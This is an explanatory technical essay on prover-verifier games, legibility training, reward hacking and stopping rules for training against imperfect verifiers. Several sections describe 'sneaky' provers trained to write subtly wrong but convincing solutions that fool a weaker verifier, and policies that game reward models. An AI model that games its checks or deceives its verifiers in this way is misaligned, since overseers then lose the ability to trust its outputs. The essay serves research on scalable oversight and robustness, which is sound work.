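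The theorem assumes that a prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. It also assumes that every problem has a positive probability of coming up and at least one correct and one wrong solution, and that the verifier's loss is zero only if its score exactly matches the truth.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models violate the theorem's assumption about provers. The models sample their responses at random, and a given network can represent only some of the possible functions. The theorem treats the two provers as separate, but in training they are one network with two prompts. The researchers think these shared weights may explain why the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round. The theorem also does not show how to reach an equilibrium.

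The proof also assumes that the verifier can be any function, including one that classifies every solution perfectly. A verifier much smaller than the prover may be unable to do this. Suppose a weak verifier cannot tell 45 from 75 and has to give both the same score $p$. With the usual logarithmic loss, its best choice is $p = 0.5$, for a loss of about 0.69. No player can then do better, so this is an equilibrium, but it is neither complete nor sound. For small verifiers, the theorem is therefore better read as a reason to choose this kind of reward than as a guarantee about the result.

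The game is also limited because one prover sends one message and the verifier cannot reply. Hammond and Adam-Day class it with the game of Anil and colleagues for this reason. In theory, debate and protocols in which the verifier asks questions can go beyond NP to PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger.

### Two practical rewards

In training, the verifier's score $V(x,z)$ is an unbounded number instead of a probability, so the researchers had to adapt the theoretical reward. Their first version is signed relative convincingness. For a batch of solutions that the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role, they subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score to get $V'$. The reward is then

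$$R_{\text{signed}} = \begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and $h$ is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role. Convincing solutions earn their score if they match the role and lose it if they do not. All solutions with average or below-average scores earn −1, whether they are right or wrong.

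Their other version, correctness-gated convincingness, gives a solution its score only if it matches the role:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the solution matches the role} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant −2 is lower than almost all of the verifier's scores. The table shows both rewards for four invented solutions to the problem about ages. The solutions' average score is zero, so $V' = V$. For simplicity, both roles produce the same batch.

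| Solution | Score $V$ | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, clearly written | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| 45, badly written | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 36 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The gated reward meets both conditions here. The signed reward breaks the role condition, since a helpful prover earns more for the wrong but convincing 75 (−0.5) than for a badly written 45 (−1). Kirchner and colleagues accepted this departure from the theory to put being convincing ahead of matching the role, and found that it helped training converge.

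### Why the gated reward trained worse

The gated reward is closer to the theory, but its verifiers took longer to become robust. With a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed fell between the first and third rounds and began to rise only from the fifth. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but took longer to learn to make them convincing.

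The table suggests why. Under the gated reward, a sneaky prover that writes the obvious error 36 earns −1.5 rather than the −2 it would earn for any correct solution. It can therefore gain from any wrong solution, even before it has learned to write convincing ones. Under the signed reward, 36 earns no more than a badly written 45, and only a wrong solution with an above-average score earns a positive reward.

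Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the two roles then drift into distinct styles, which makes their solutions worse training data for the next verifier. Suppose that 90% of the helpful prover's solutions and 10% of the sneaky prover's are correct, and that the verifier trains on equal numbers from both. A verifier that only recognised each prover's style would be right 90% of the time without checking any arithmetic. In the next round, the sneaky prover could fool it by writing wrong solutions in the helpful prover's style. Keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions in the data does not solve this, because nearly all the correct ones could still come from the helpful prover.

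To measure the drift, the researchers saved the prover every 400 steps and trained a very small model, the discriminator, to identify which role had produced each checkpoint's solutions. They report its area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Under the signed reward, the value came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

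This pattern fits the explanation, but it does not show which change caused the other. The roles might become harder to separate because the verifier has improved, since a verifier that can check the mathematics would force the sneaky prover to imitate good solutions closely. The researchers also tuned the mix of old and new training data for the signed reward and reused it for the gated reward, which might do better with its own settings. Putting both roles' solutions in a common style before the verifier sees them would test the explanation more directly.

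### Attacks on later verifiers

The signed reward made the verifier steadily harder to fool. Because the shared weights might have held the sneaky prover back, Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separate provers that played only the sneaky role. Each attack used the signed, gated or approval-only reward. Over five rounds, all three kinds of attacker needed more steps to find an exploit. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to the signed and approval-only attacks until the fourth round. Verifiers a hundredth of its size withstood all three attacks after the first round.

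The verifier's robustness carried over to rewards it was not trained against, which is useful. But all three attacks train a similar model in similar ways, and the researchers did not try methods that use the verifier's weights.

The errors that still passed became more local. In one solution from early in the second round, the prover discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" for several sentences instead of doing the calculation. A later sneaky solution concerns two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The correct answer is $75 each, because they need 2.875 gallons and so buy three. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25. The remaining steps are consistent with that figure and lead to four gallons and $100 each.

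The researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of such solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. So the flaws became rarer, but GPT-4 could still find them. This suggests that sneaky provers could produce training data for models that learn to criticise solutions.

The size of the verifier mattered, as it did in iterative Goodharting. Training went similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. At a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers. One of them answered the problem about ages by repeatedly writing about introducing useful notation, then converted the ages into dollars and arrived at 385. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the provers trained against it were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner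 and colleagues cannot rule out that better settings would have made training work at both extremes.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

These experiments mainly tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions as correct or incorrect, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors received no feedback on their judgements. Each worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue, and saw a balanced, randomly assigned set of correct and incorrect solutions. The study collected 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four people whose performance was indistinguishable from guessing.

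People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, they did about as well as on solutions from the model before reinforcement learning, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems. This supports the idea that a small verifier can stand in for a person when the aim is clear writing. However, the training only preserved the legibility of the model's original solutions, which is less impressive than OpenAI's summary suggests when it describes the training as making text easier for people to evaluate.

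The wrong solutions in this study were also honest mistakes by the helpful prover. Only the ten-person pilot tested whether people could catch deliberate deception. Participants' accuracy on sneaky solutions was comparatively high but fell from round to round. If this fall is a real effect of the training, then the training makes the helpful prover easier to check and the sneaky prover harder to catch, and a developer should release only the helpful one. But fatigue could also explain the fall.

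The results also provide little evidence about problems that the prover always gets wrong, where a reader's check would matter most. The study used only problems for which a prover had produced both correct and wrong solutions in 128 attempts, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round.

### The legibility tax

For comparison, the contractors judged solutions from the prover that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for correctness. This prover solved the most problems, but during training it began to work through each question in several ways, and later its solutions became unreadable. The contractors were slower and less accurate when judging solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into the run than when judging the initial model's solutions, and the decline was greatest on problems that the prover could not reliably solve.

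The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds, but according to OpenAI it gained only half as much as the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. The difference is called the legibility tax, the accuracy that a developer gives up to get solutions that are easier to check.

The size of the tax is uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only run early, when its solutions were less accurate but more legible, although they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. A fair test would compare the helpful prover with that earlier checkpoint. They also think their method may exaggerate the tax, because the prover has to use the same text to work out the problem and to explain the solution.

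Newer models show a similar but weak tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer, from 12 open models. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each trace and measured how often the small models could then finish the problem correctly. More accurate reasoning models tended to be less helpful to the small ones, with a rank correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was among the most accurate, so a model can be both accurate and helpful to small models. The models also differ in many ways besides how far their developers optimised them for correctness, and a trace that helps a reader finish a problem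 does not necessarily let the reader find a mistake in it. Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure somewhat predicted whether weak models could verify traces in mathematics and logic, but was less predictive for traces that depend on facts.

### Separating the solver from the explanation

One way to avoid the tax is to have one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this in 2024, partly because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee turned the idea into a decoupled prover-verifier game. They train a solver for correctness alone, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and argue for it convincingly, while the sneaky translator sees the correct answer and argues for a different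 one.

The paper proves a counterpart to Theorem 1. At a verifier-first equilibrium, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution. Unlike Theorem 1, this result does not require the prover to be right on every problem, because completeness applies only when the solver's answer is correct. If the solver is wrong, the verifier should reject the translation.

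The practical reward adapts signed relative convincingness. Here $v'$ is the verifier's score after normalising it within a group of translations:

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the answer does not fit the role, or } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if the translator is sneaky, or is faithful to a correct solver} \\ -v' & \text{if the translator is faithful to a wrong solver} \end{cases}$$

The last line is meant to discourage convincing translations of wrong answers, but it only partly does. With four translations in a group, as in the experiment, $v'$ cannot exceed about 1.7. A very convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore receives about −1.7 at worst, which is still higher than the −2 for an unconvincing one.

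Kim and Lee used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b-chat as both solver and translator, with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 grade-school test problems, the untrained model got 9.6% right and the trained solver got 57.0%. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, and the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in their version of the ordinary game got only 22.3% right.

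In these results, translation preserved the solver's accuracy, as expected, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The size of the advantage over the ordinary game is also doubtful, because the reproduction used different models and a different training algorithm, and its prover could not reason before writing its solution. The researchers say this last difference could itself explain much of the lost accuracy.

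Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check. They observed that translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows that shorter is not always clearer. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 42 and 126 and then answers 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator calculates the same two numbers and answers 126. A reader has to do the addition to tell which answer is right.

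Even a clear translation may not describe how the solver reached its answer. This does not matter for checking the answer, because a proof's validity does not depend on who found it. But the solver's original working would be better evidence of what it was doing.

### The need for known answers

All of these methods use known answers, both to label the verifier's training data and to check whether the prover has matched its role. But people usually train against an unreliable verifier because they lack such answers. OpenAI counts it as an advantage that the method relies less on human judgements of legibility, but the method depends on known answers instead.

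Where answers are known, the method can still be preferable to rewarding correctness alone, because it also produces solutions that people can follow and a verifier that has faced deliberate attacks. Kirchner and colleagues hope that both would carry over to problems without known answers, especially after training on varied subjects. They did not test this, since all their problems were grade-school mathematics with fairly standard solutions. They expect the method to help little with judgements that people cannot put into words, such as recognising a face.

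Developers can also create errors instead of waiting for a prover to make them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model corrupts a correct step of reasoning, for example by changing 3 × 3 to 3 × 5, and a second model learns to detect the corruption. The researchers then know that the step is wrong without solving the problem themselves, provided that the change introduces an error. Changing 5 × 9 to 9 × 5, for instance, would not. The method reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it, because it still requires steps known to be correct.

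A third possibility is to let the verifier supply the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows what can happen without a reference answer. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school problems, judged its own answers and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the reward was instead an exact match with the known answer, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's approval did not inflate. The training algorithm and data were the same in both cases, so the use of known answers explains the different results.

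Zhou then had the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told only to recompute the answer. False acceptances stayed at zero when Zhou used the new procedure as the training reward.

The limit of this remedy follows from how it works. If the judge's answer is independent of the prover's and it accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

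$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $f$ is the false acceptance rate and $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the prover got wrong. In the experiment, $s$ was about 93%, far above the accuracy of the prover, which had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. A judge weaker than its prover would be in the opposite position. Whenever its own answer was wrong, it would reject a correct solution, however clearly the prover had explained it.

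## Stopping rules that use known answers

Developers who have known answers can also use them to decide when to stop training. To keep the best prover, they need to find the checkpoint where accuracy peaks, but if they want exploits to train the next verifier, they need to let the prover continue until it has found some. The rules that Kirchner and colleagues used are mainly for collecting exploits.

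### One run under three rules

Suppose a developer trains a prover only to win the verifier's approval. The prover's accuracy is 0.50 at the start, 0.70 after 1,000 steps, 0.60 after 2,000, 0.30 after 3,000 and 0.15 after 4,000. The developer saves a checkpoint at each of these points and samples 100 solutions from every checkpoint the run reaches.

| The run ends | Last step | Final accuracy | Best saved accuracy | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
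|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first fall | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 180 | 120 |
| After two falls in a row | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 210 | 190 |
| Once accuracy is below 0.20 | 4,000 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 225 | 275 |

A rule that stops training when accuracy falls cannot end the run at the peak, step 1,000, because the fall comes later. To get the best prover, the developer therefore has to train past the peak and go back to the weights saved there. Keeping only the final weights would lose between 10 and 55 points of accuracy, depending on the rule.

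The longest run is the most useful for training the next verifier. The checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 4,000 produced 155 of the 275 wrong solutions, and these are the most likely to contain exploits. Wrong solutions from the start of the run are mostly ordinary mistakes, which the verifier may already reject. The last checkpoint alone would be a poor source because it has only 15 correct solutions to balance its 85 wrong ones.

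A single run can serve both purposes if the developer saves checkpoints. The developer continues the run until accuracy collapses, keeps the prover from step 1,000, and trains the next verifier on samples from the whole run. This takes some extra computation.

### How the prover-verifier experiments end a round

Kirchner and colleagues used different rules for different kinds of training:

| Training | A round ends |
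|---|---|
| Approval-only reward | When mean training accuracy over the last 80 steps is below 0.2 |
| Signed reward, two roles | When the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Gated reward, two roles | When the same is true and the sneaky prover's accuracy is below 5% |
| Other runs | After a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps |

The 80-step average prevents one bad batch from ending a round, but it lags behind the prover's current accuracy. If accuracy is falling by five points every 100 steps, it is about 0.18 when the average reaches 0.20. The rule also doesn't use approval, so it would end a round in which accuracy collapsed for a reason other than an exploit, such as solutions hitting the length limit.

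The rules for the two roles compare average verifier scores, and known answers are needed to separate each role's correct solutions from its wrong ones. Under the gated reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy drops quickly while its scores rise slowly, so the score comparison usually determines when the round ends.

The runs with fixed lengths include the one that rewarded only correctness and some of those that compared verifier sizes. The researchers saw no qualitative difference between rounds of fixed length and rounds that stopped early.

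None of these rules prevents the helpful prover's accuracy from declining towards the end of each round. The main study of human judgement used solutions from the prover's last checkpoint, so the contractors probably did not see solutions from the most accurate version. If the reported accuracies come from the same checkpoints, the stopping rule may account for part of the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee used a similar rule in their decoupled game, which took a moving average of the scores and set a limit of eight passes through the data. The faithful translator did not become less accurate during a round, so continuing the round until the sneaky translator succeeded did little harm. In their reproduction of the ordinary game, the helpful prover's accuracy did decline within rounds.

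### Choosing a checkpoint to keep

In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of checkpoint from the decision to end training. They trained classifiers on tables and images and compared two procedures. One ran training to its full length and then picked the checkpoint with the best validation score. The other ended training once the validation score had not improved for a set number of epochs.

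After a full run, selecting checkpoints by the measure of interest, such as accuracy, often worked as well as or better than selecting them by a loss function. Using the same measure to end the run as well could work worse. These experiments used ordinary supervised learning, so they do not show which rule is best for provers. But in both settings, a rule that ends training also prevents later checkpoints from being selected. If the invented run had gone 0.50, 0.70, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.78, stopping after two falls would have missed the best prover.

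In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their two-fall rule in a simulation of a computing service that trains many models. The rule ends a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. Of the simulated reinforcement-learning runs, 60% peaked and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly ended 64.5% of the improving runs.

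The number of falls required to stop a run has to suit the frequency of testing. With a test after every 15% of training, a rule that required four falls almost never stopped a run, probably because too few tests remained after the peak. Testing after every 5% saved 24% of the planned computation, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%.

These results depend on the curves that Zhang and colleagues built into the simulation. Real runs can also level off, and then random measurement errors would often trigger the rule. If true accuracy is constant and the errors are independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Stopping on a plateau does little harm unless the plateau is temporary, in which case the run misses later gains.

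A fixed step number has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how the run is going. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak-verifier run peaked at step 200 with a HealthBench score of 0.293. Stopping the strong-verifier run at that step would have been too early, because it was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Picking the highest score also makes the chosen prover look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 0.70 and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 problems. The highest measured accuracy will be about 0.79 on average, by chance. The developer therefore needs to estimate the chosen prover's accuracy on problems that they did not use to choose it.

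### Steps to an exploit as a measure of robustness

Ending a round when the prover succeeds also shows how many steps the prover needed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* calls the time until reward hacking the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. Policies could train for three times as many steps against reward models improved with its method before they showed reward hacking.

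Kirchner and colleagues likewise counted the steps their separate attackers needed to succeed. An attacker using the signed or gated reward succeeded when 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker using the approval-only reward succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%.

These thresholds can miss serious failures. A prover whose accuracy fell from 70% to 30% and stayed there would never reach 20%, so the verifier would count as robust despite the over-optimisation. Comparing average scores can also hide a rare exploit. If one wrong solution in 20 completely fools the verifier and the rest get low scores, the average may remain low.

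Many runs also reach the step limit without meeting the threshold. A result of "more than 8,000 steps" does not show whether the verifier would have failed at step 8,001 or never, and it cannot rank two verifiers that both reach the limit. In the fourth round of Kim and Lee's reproduction, the sneaky prover's score did not catch up within the eight passes, and they ended the experiment there. If attacks on three verifiers take 3,000 steps, 5,000 steps and more than 8,000 steps, their mean is at least 5,333, but how much higher is unknown.

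The separate attackers keep the two roles from interfering with each other, but the threshold for the signed and gated attacks still depends on the scores of the helpful prover's solutions.

The amount of optimisation in a step depends on the training setup. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step, so an attack might succeed against the same verifier in 2,000 steps instead of 4,000. The batch size, the KL penalty and the prover's starting weights also matter. Kirchner and colleagues used the same default learning rate and penalty throughout, so they could compare their own verifiers, but their step counts would be of little use for comparison with those from another laboratory with different models and settings.

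The choice of attack can matter even more. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* includes a test on 128 prompts in which an attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to a response that a gold model scored lower. A policy trained for three times the optimal time succeeded on 7.6% of the prompts, while a policy trained specifically to find responses on which two reward models disagreed succeeded on all of them. A developer who tried only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the reward model's robustness.

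The number of steps to an exploit therefore measures how much computation one kind of attack needs. Kirchner and colleagues interpret their results this way, as a general increase in the computation needed to fool the verifier. The measure is useful when all the settings match, but it does not establish soundness.

### How many labelled problems a fall requires

Small falls in accuracy are expensive to detect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed to distinguish two accuracies, $p_1$ and $p_2$. When each checkpoint solves a separate random set of problems, it becomes

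$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For a fall from 0.74 to 0.72, the sum in square brackets is 0.394, so $n$ = 7.84 × 0.394 / 0.0004, or about 7,700 problems per checkpoint. A fall from 0.70 to 0.50 needs only about 90, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

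A rule that waits for accuracy to collapse therefore needs few problems. By the same formula, about a dozen are enough to detect a fall from 0.70 to 0.20. Finding the peak is much harder, since accuracy usually changes slowly around it. Missing a single two-point fall does little harm, but ten in a row would lower accuracy by 20 points. A developer should therefore compare each checkpoint with both the previous one and the best earlier one.

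Testing every checkpoint on the same problems reduces the number of problems needed. Suppose the number of correct answers on 1,000 problems falls from 740 to 720. If the two checkpoints' results were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 20 problems, as large as the fall. But suppose 60 problems changed from right to wrong, 40 changed from wrong to right, and the other 900 did not change. Only the 100 changes contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error is about 10. At this rate of change, about 2,000 problems would be enough instead of 7,700.

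The reduction in the number of problems needed is larger when the two sets of results agree more closely. In 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same problems reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction would be larger for neighbouring checkpoints from one run if they agree more closely than different models do, which they may.

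Sampling several answers to each problem also makes smaller differences detectable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 problems, where sampling ten answers per problem instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The extra answers need no new labels if a program can compare final answers with a key, and the same key works at every checkpoint, but if people have to grade each solution, every extra answer and checkpoint adds to their work.

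Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if accuracy never changes. Kotawala found that a method designed for repeated testing roughly doubled the threshold a difference had to pass.

The access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues shows how easily a small test can miss a real fall in the true score. Under the sufficiency verifier, the true score fell by 0.064 on 96 held-out cases, where each score had a standard error of about 0.02. The held-out checks during training used only eight cases, for which the standard error would be about 0.07, larger than the drop itself. The researchers could still follow the true score during training because their exact verifier also scored every training output.

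A developer cannot use an answer key to tell when correct solutions become hard to follow, so it does not provide the principled stopping rule for legibility that Kirchner and colleagues lacked. The developer could instead measure how accurately people judge the solutions. Detecting a fall in their accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75 would take about 1,100 independent judgements per checkpoint, or nearly 14 hours of work at 45 seconds each. The developer would also have to decide how much of the prover's accuracy to give up for legibility.

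## Detecting degradation without known answers

Developers who train against an unreliable verifier usually lack the known answers that would reveal a fall in accuracy, and the verifier's approval can keep rising after accuracy has peaked. Training loss, which the training algorithm minimises, may not help either. In a simulation of a training service, Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that ended a run when its loss levelled off. The rule stopped 38.3% of the declining runs and 24.7% of the improving ones. But they had given both kinds of run similar loss curves, so the poor result follows from that assumption.

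Researchers have proposed four substitutes for known answers: a limit on how wrong the verifier can be, a measure of how unusual the prover's responses have become, scores on other tasks, and records of earlier runs.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that works without knowledge of the true reward, using only a limit on how much the proxy reward can differ from it. The theory covers decision problems with a finite number of states and actions.

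The vector $\eta$ records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. If the vector $R$ lists the reward for each action in each state, the policy's expected reward is the dot product $\eta \cdot R$. The possible values of $\eta$ fill a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. The reward $R$ gives a direction in this space, and training moves $\eta$ as far as it can in that direction.

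Karwowski and colleagues then measure the difference between the proxy and the true reward as an angle. Before measuring it, they project both rewards onto the polytope's space, which removes the parts that no change of policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Two dimensions are enough to show how accuracy can fall. Suppose a prover sees two problems equally often and has one correct and one wrong solution available for each. Let $x$ be the probability that it solves the first problem correctly, and $y$ the probability that it uses an exploit, the wrong solution, on the second. Each policy is then a point $(x, y)$ in a square. On the first problem, the verifier scores the correct solution 0.98 and the wrong one 0.02. On the second, it scores the correct solution 0.60 and the exploit 0.88. Raising $x$ and $y$ therefore increases the score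 in the ratio 0.96 to 0.28, so the proxy increases fastest in the direction (0.96, 0.28). Accuracy increases fastest in the direction (1, −1), about 61° away.

Training starts in the middle of the square and follows the proxy's direction until $x$ reaches 1. It cannot raise $x$ any further, so it continues up the edge by raising $y$ alone.

| Position | $x$ | $y$ | Approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
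| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 50% |
| Where the path meets the edge | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 68% |
| Final corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 50% |

Accuracy rises at first because the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°. At the boundary, the prover can gain approval only by using the exploit more often, so accuracy falls. Karwowski and colleagues explain falls in larger problems in the same way: each boundary turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and any of these turns may cause the true reward to start falling.

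### The stopping theorem

Let $A$ be the current policy and $B$ the next one. The theorem states that some reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy prefers $A$ to $B$ if and only if

$$\frac{J_1(B) - J_1(A)}{\lVert \eta_B - \eta_A \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

where $J_1$ is the expected proxy reward and $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's vector after projection. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the step and the proxy's direction, the condition reduces to $\varphi + \theta > 90°$. The true reward may point up to $\theta$ further away from the step than the proxy does, and a step lowers any reward that points more than 90° away from it.

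The rule is to stop before the first step that meets this condition. On the first stretch of the example, $\varphi$ is zero and the sum is 61°, so no true reward within the limit can fall. On the edge, $\varphi$ is about 74° and the sum is 135°. Under the rule, optimisation therefore stops at the bend, where accuracy is 68%.

If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases during training, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. Steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, has this property. With an algorithm that doesn't have this property, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents true reward from falling.

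Planning for the worst case can mean stopping training too early. Suppose the verifier is also right about the second problem, so that the supposed exploit is the correct solution. The true direction is then (1, 1), which is only 29° from the proxy, and accuracy would rise from 82% at the bend to 100% at the corner. A developer who knows only that the angle is at most 61° cannot tell the two cases apart and has to stop at the bend in both.

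### Tests on small decision problems

To measure falls in the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues scale it so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true reward reached as optimisation increases, minus the true reward at the end. In the square it is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

The researchers sampled grid worlds, grids with a cliff edge, randomly generated problems and branching trees. In each, they generated a true reward and an unrelated one, then used mixtures of the two as proxies. Of 30,400 results, 19.3% had a positive drop height. In a separate set of random problems, larger angles tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often a language-model judge would cause a drop.

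The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. In the randomly generated problems, the mean loss was about 10% but the median was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss. The tests also favoured the rule, because the researchers had generated both rewards and could calculate the angle between them.

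### Finding a limit on the angle for a judge

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from how the reward was learned and how much data was used, or from direct evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgements. Direct evaluation requires some of the answers that the developer lacks. Even with a few labelled examples, it is unclear which responses should count towards the angle.

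For a single prompt, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between score and correctness over all possible responses, each counted equally. Judge MCC is the same kind of correlation, but only over the responses that the prover actually writes. In the earlier example with 100 solutions at each checkpoint, judge MCC fell from 0.71 to 0.29. As cosines, these values correspond to angles of about 45° and 73°. The MCC fell because the prover was writing more of the responses that the verifier misjudged, although the verifier itself had not changed. A limit of 45°, set early in training, would have been too small. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the limit is too small, the true reward may fall as far as it would without the rule.

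Counting every possible response would avoid this problem but would probably make the limit useless, because nearly all strings of text are gibberish. If a judge accepted 1% of all strings, and one string in a billion was a correct solution, the correlation would be about 0.0003 even if the judge accepted every correct solution. The angle would be almost exactly 90°, and the rule would stop training at the first slight bend.

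The rule also requires distances between policies in the polytope. Even in the small problems, the researchers could not compute the exact projection efficiently and had to approximate the steepest path. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining degradation than for monitoring language models in practice.

A stopping condition could suggest when to ask for expert judgement. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that trains until the condition is met, asks an expert source for a more accurate reward and a smaller limit on its error, and then resumes training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the expert source can make the limit as small as needed. It reduces the number of expert evaluations but does not remove the need for them.

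### Outliers inside a reward model

Another approach is to look for responses unlike those the model wrote before reinforcement learning. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector, typically of 128 or 256 numbers, before scoring it. The reward model is trained to keep information that predicts human preferences and is penalised for keeping anything else.

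They then measure how far a response's vector $s$ lies from those of the original model's responses, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the original vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A response 6 units from the mean has a distance of 3 if the original responses have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, and 12 if their standard deviation is 0.5.

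If the original vectors follow a normal distribution, a statistical test can identify improbably large distances. Miao and colleagues flag a response if the original model would produce one at least that distant less than 1% of the time. With 128 dimensions, this means a squared distance above about 168. The warning signal is the share of responses flagged, which should be about 1% if nothing has changed.

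In experiments with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in training with an ordinary reward model and later rose sharply. The responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were mostly outliers, and the researchers saw the same pattern on 15 datasets. They also used the signal to stop training early, and on two datasets the resulting Llama2-7B model had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than one trained with a KL penalty.

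Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots but do not report what share of hacked responses the test misses or what share of good ones it flags, which a developer would need to know. GPT-4 checked only for severe repetition, excessive caution and digression. A short, relevant solution that gives the wrong answer of 75 to the problem about ages has none of these faults. An outlier test could easily miss it, while flagging a correct solution written in a new style.

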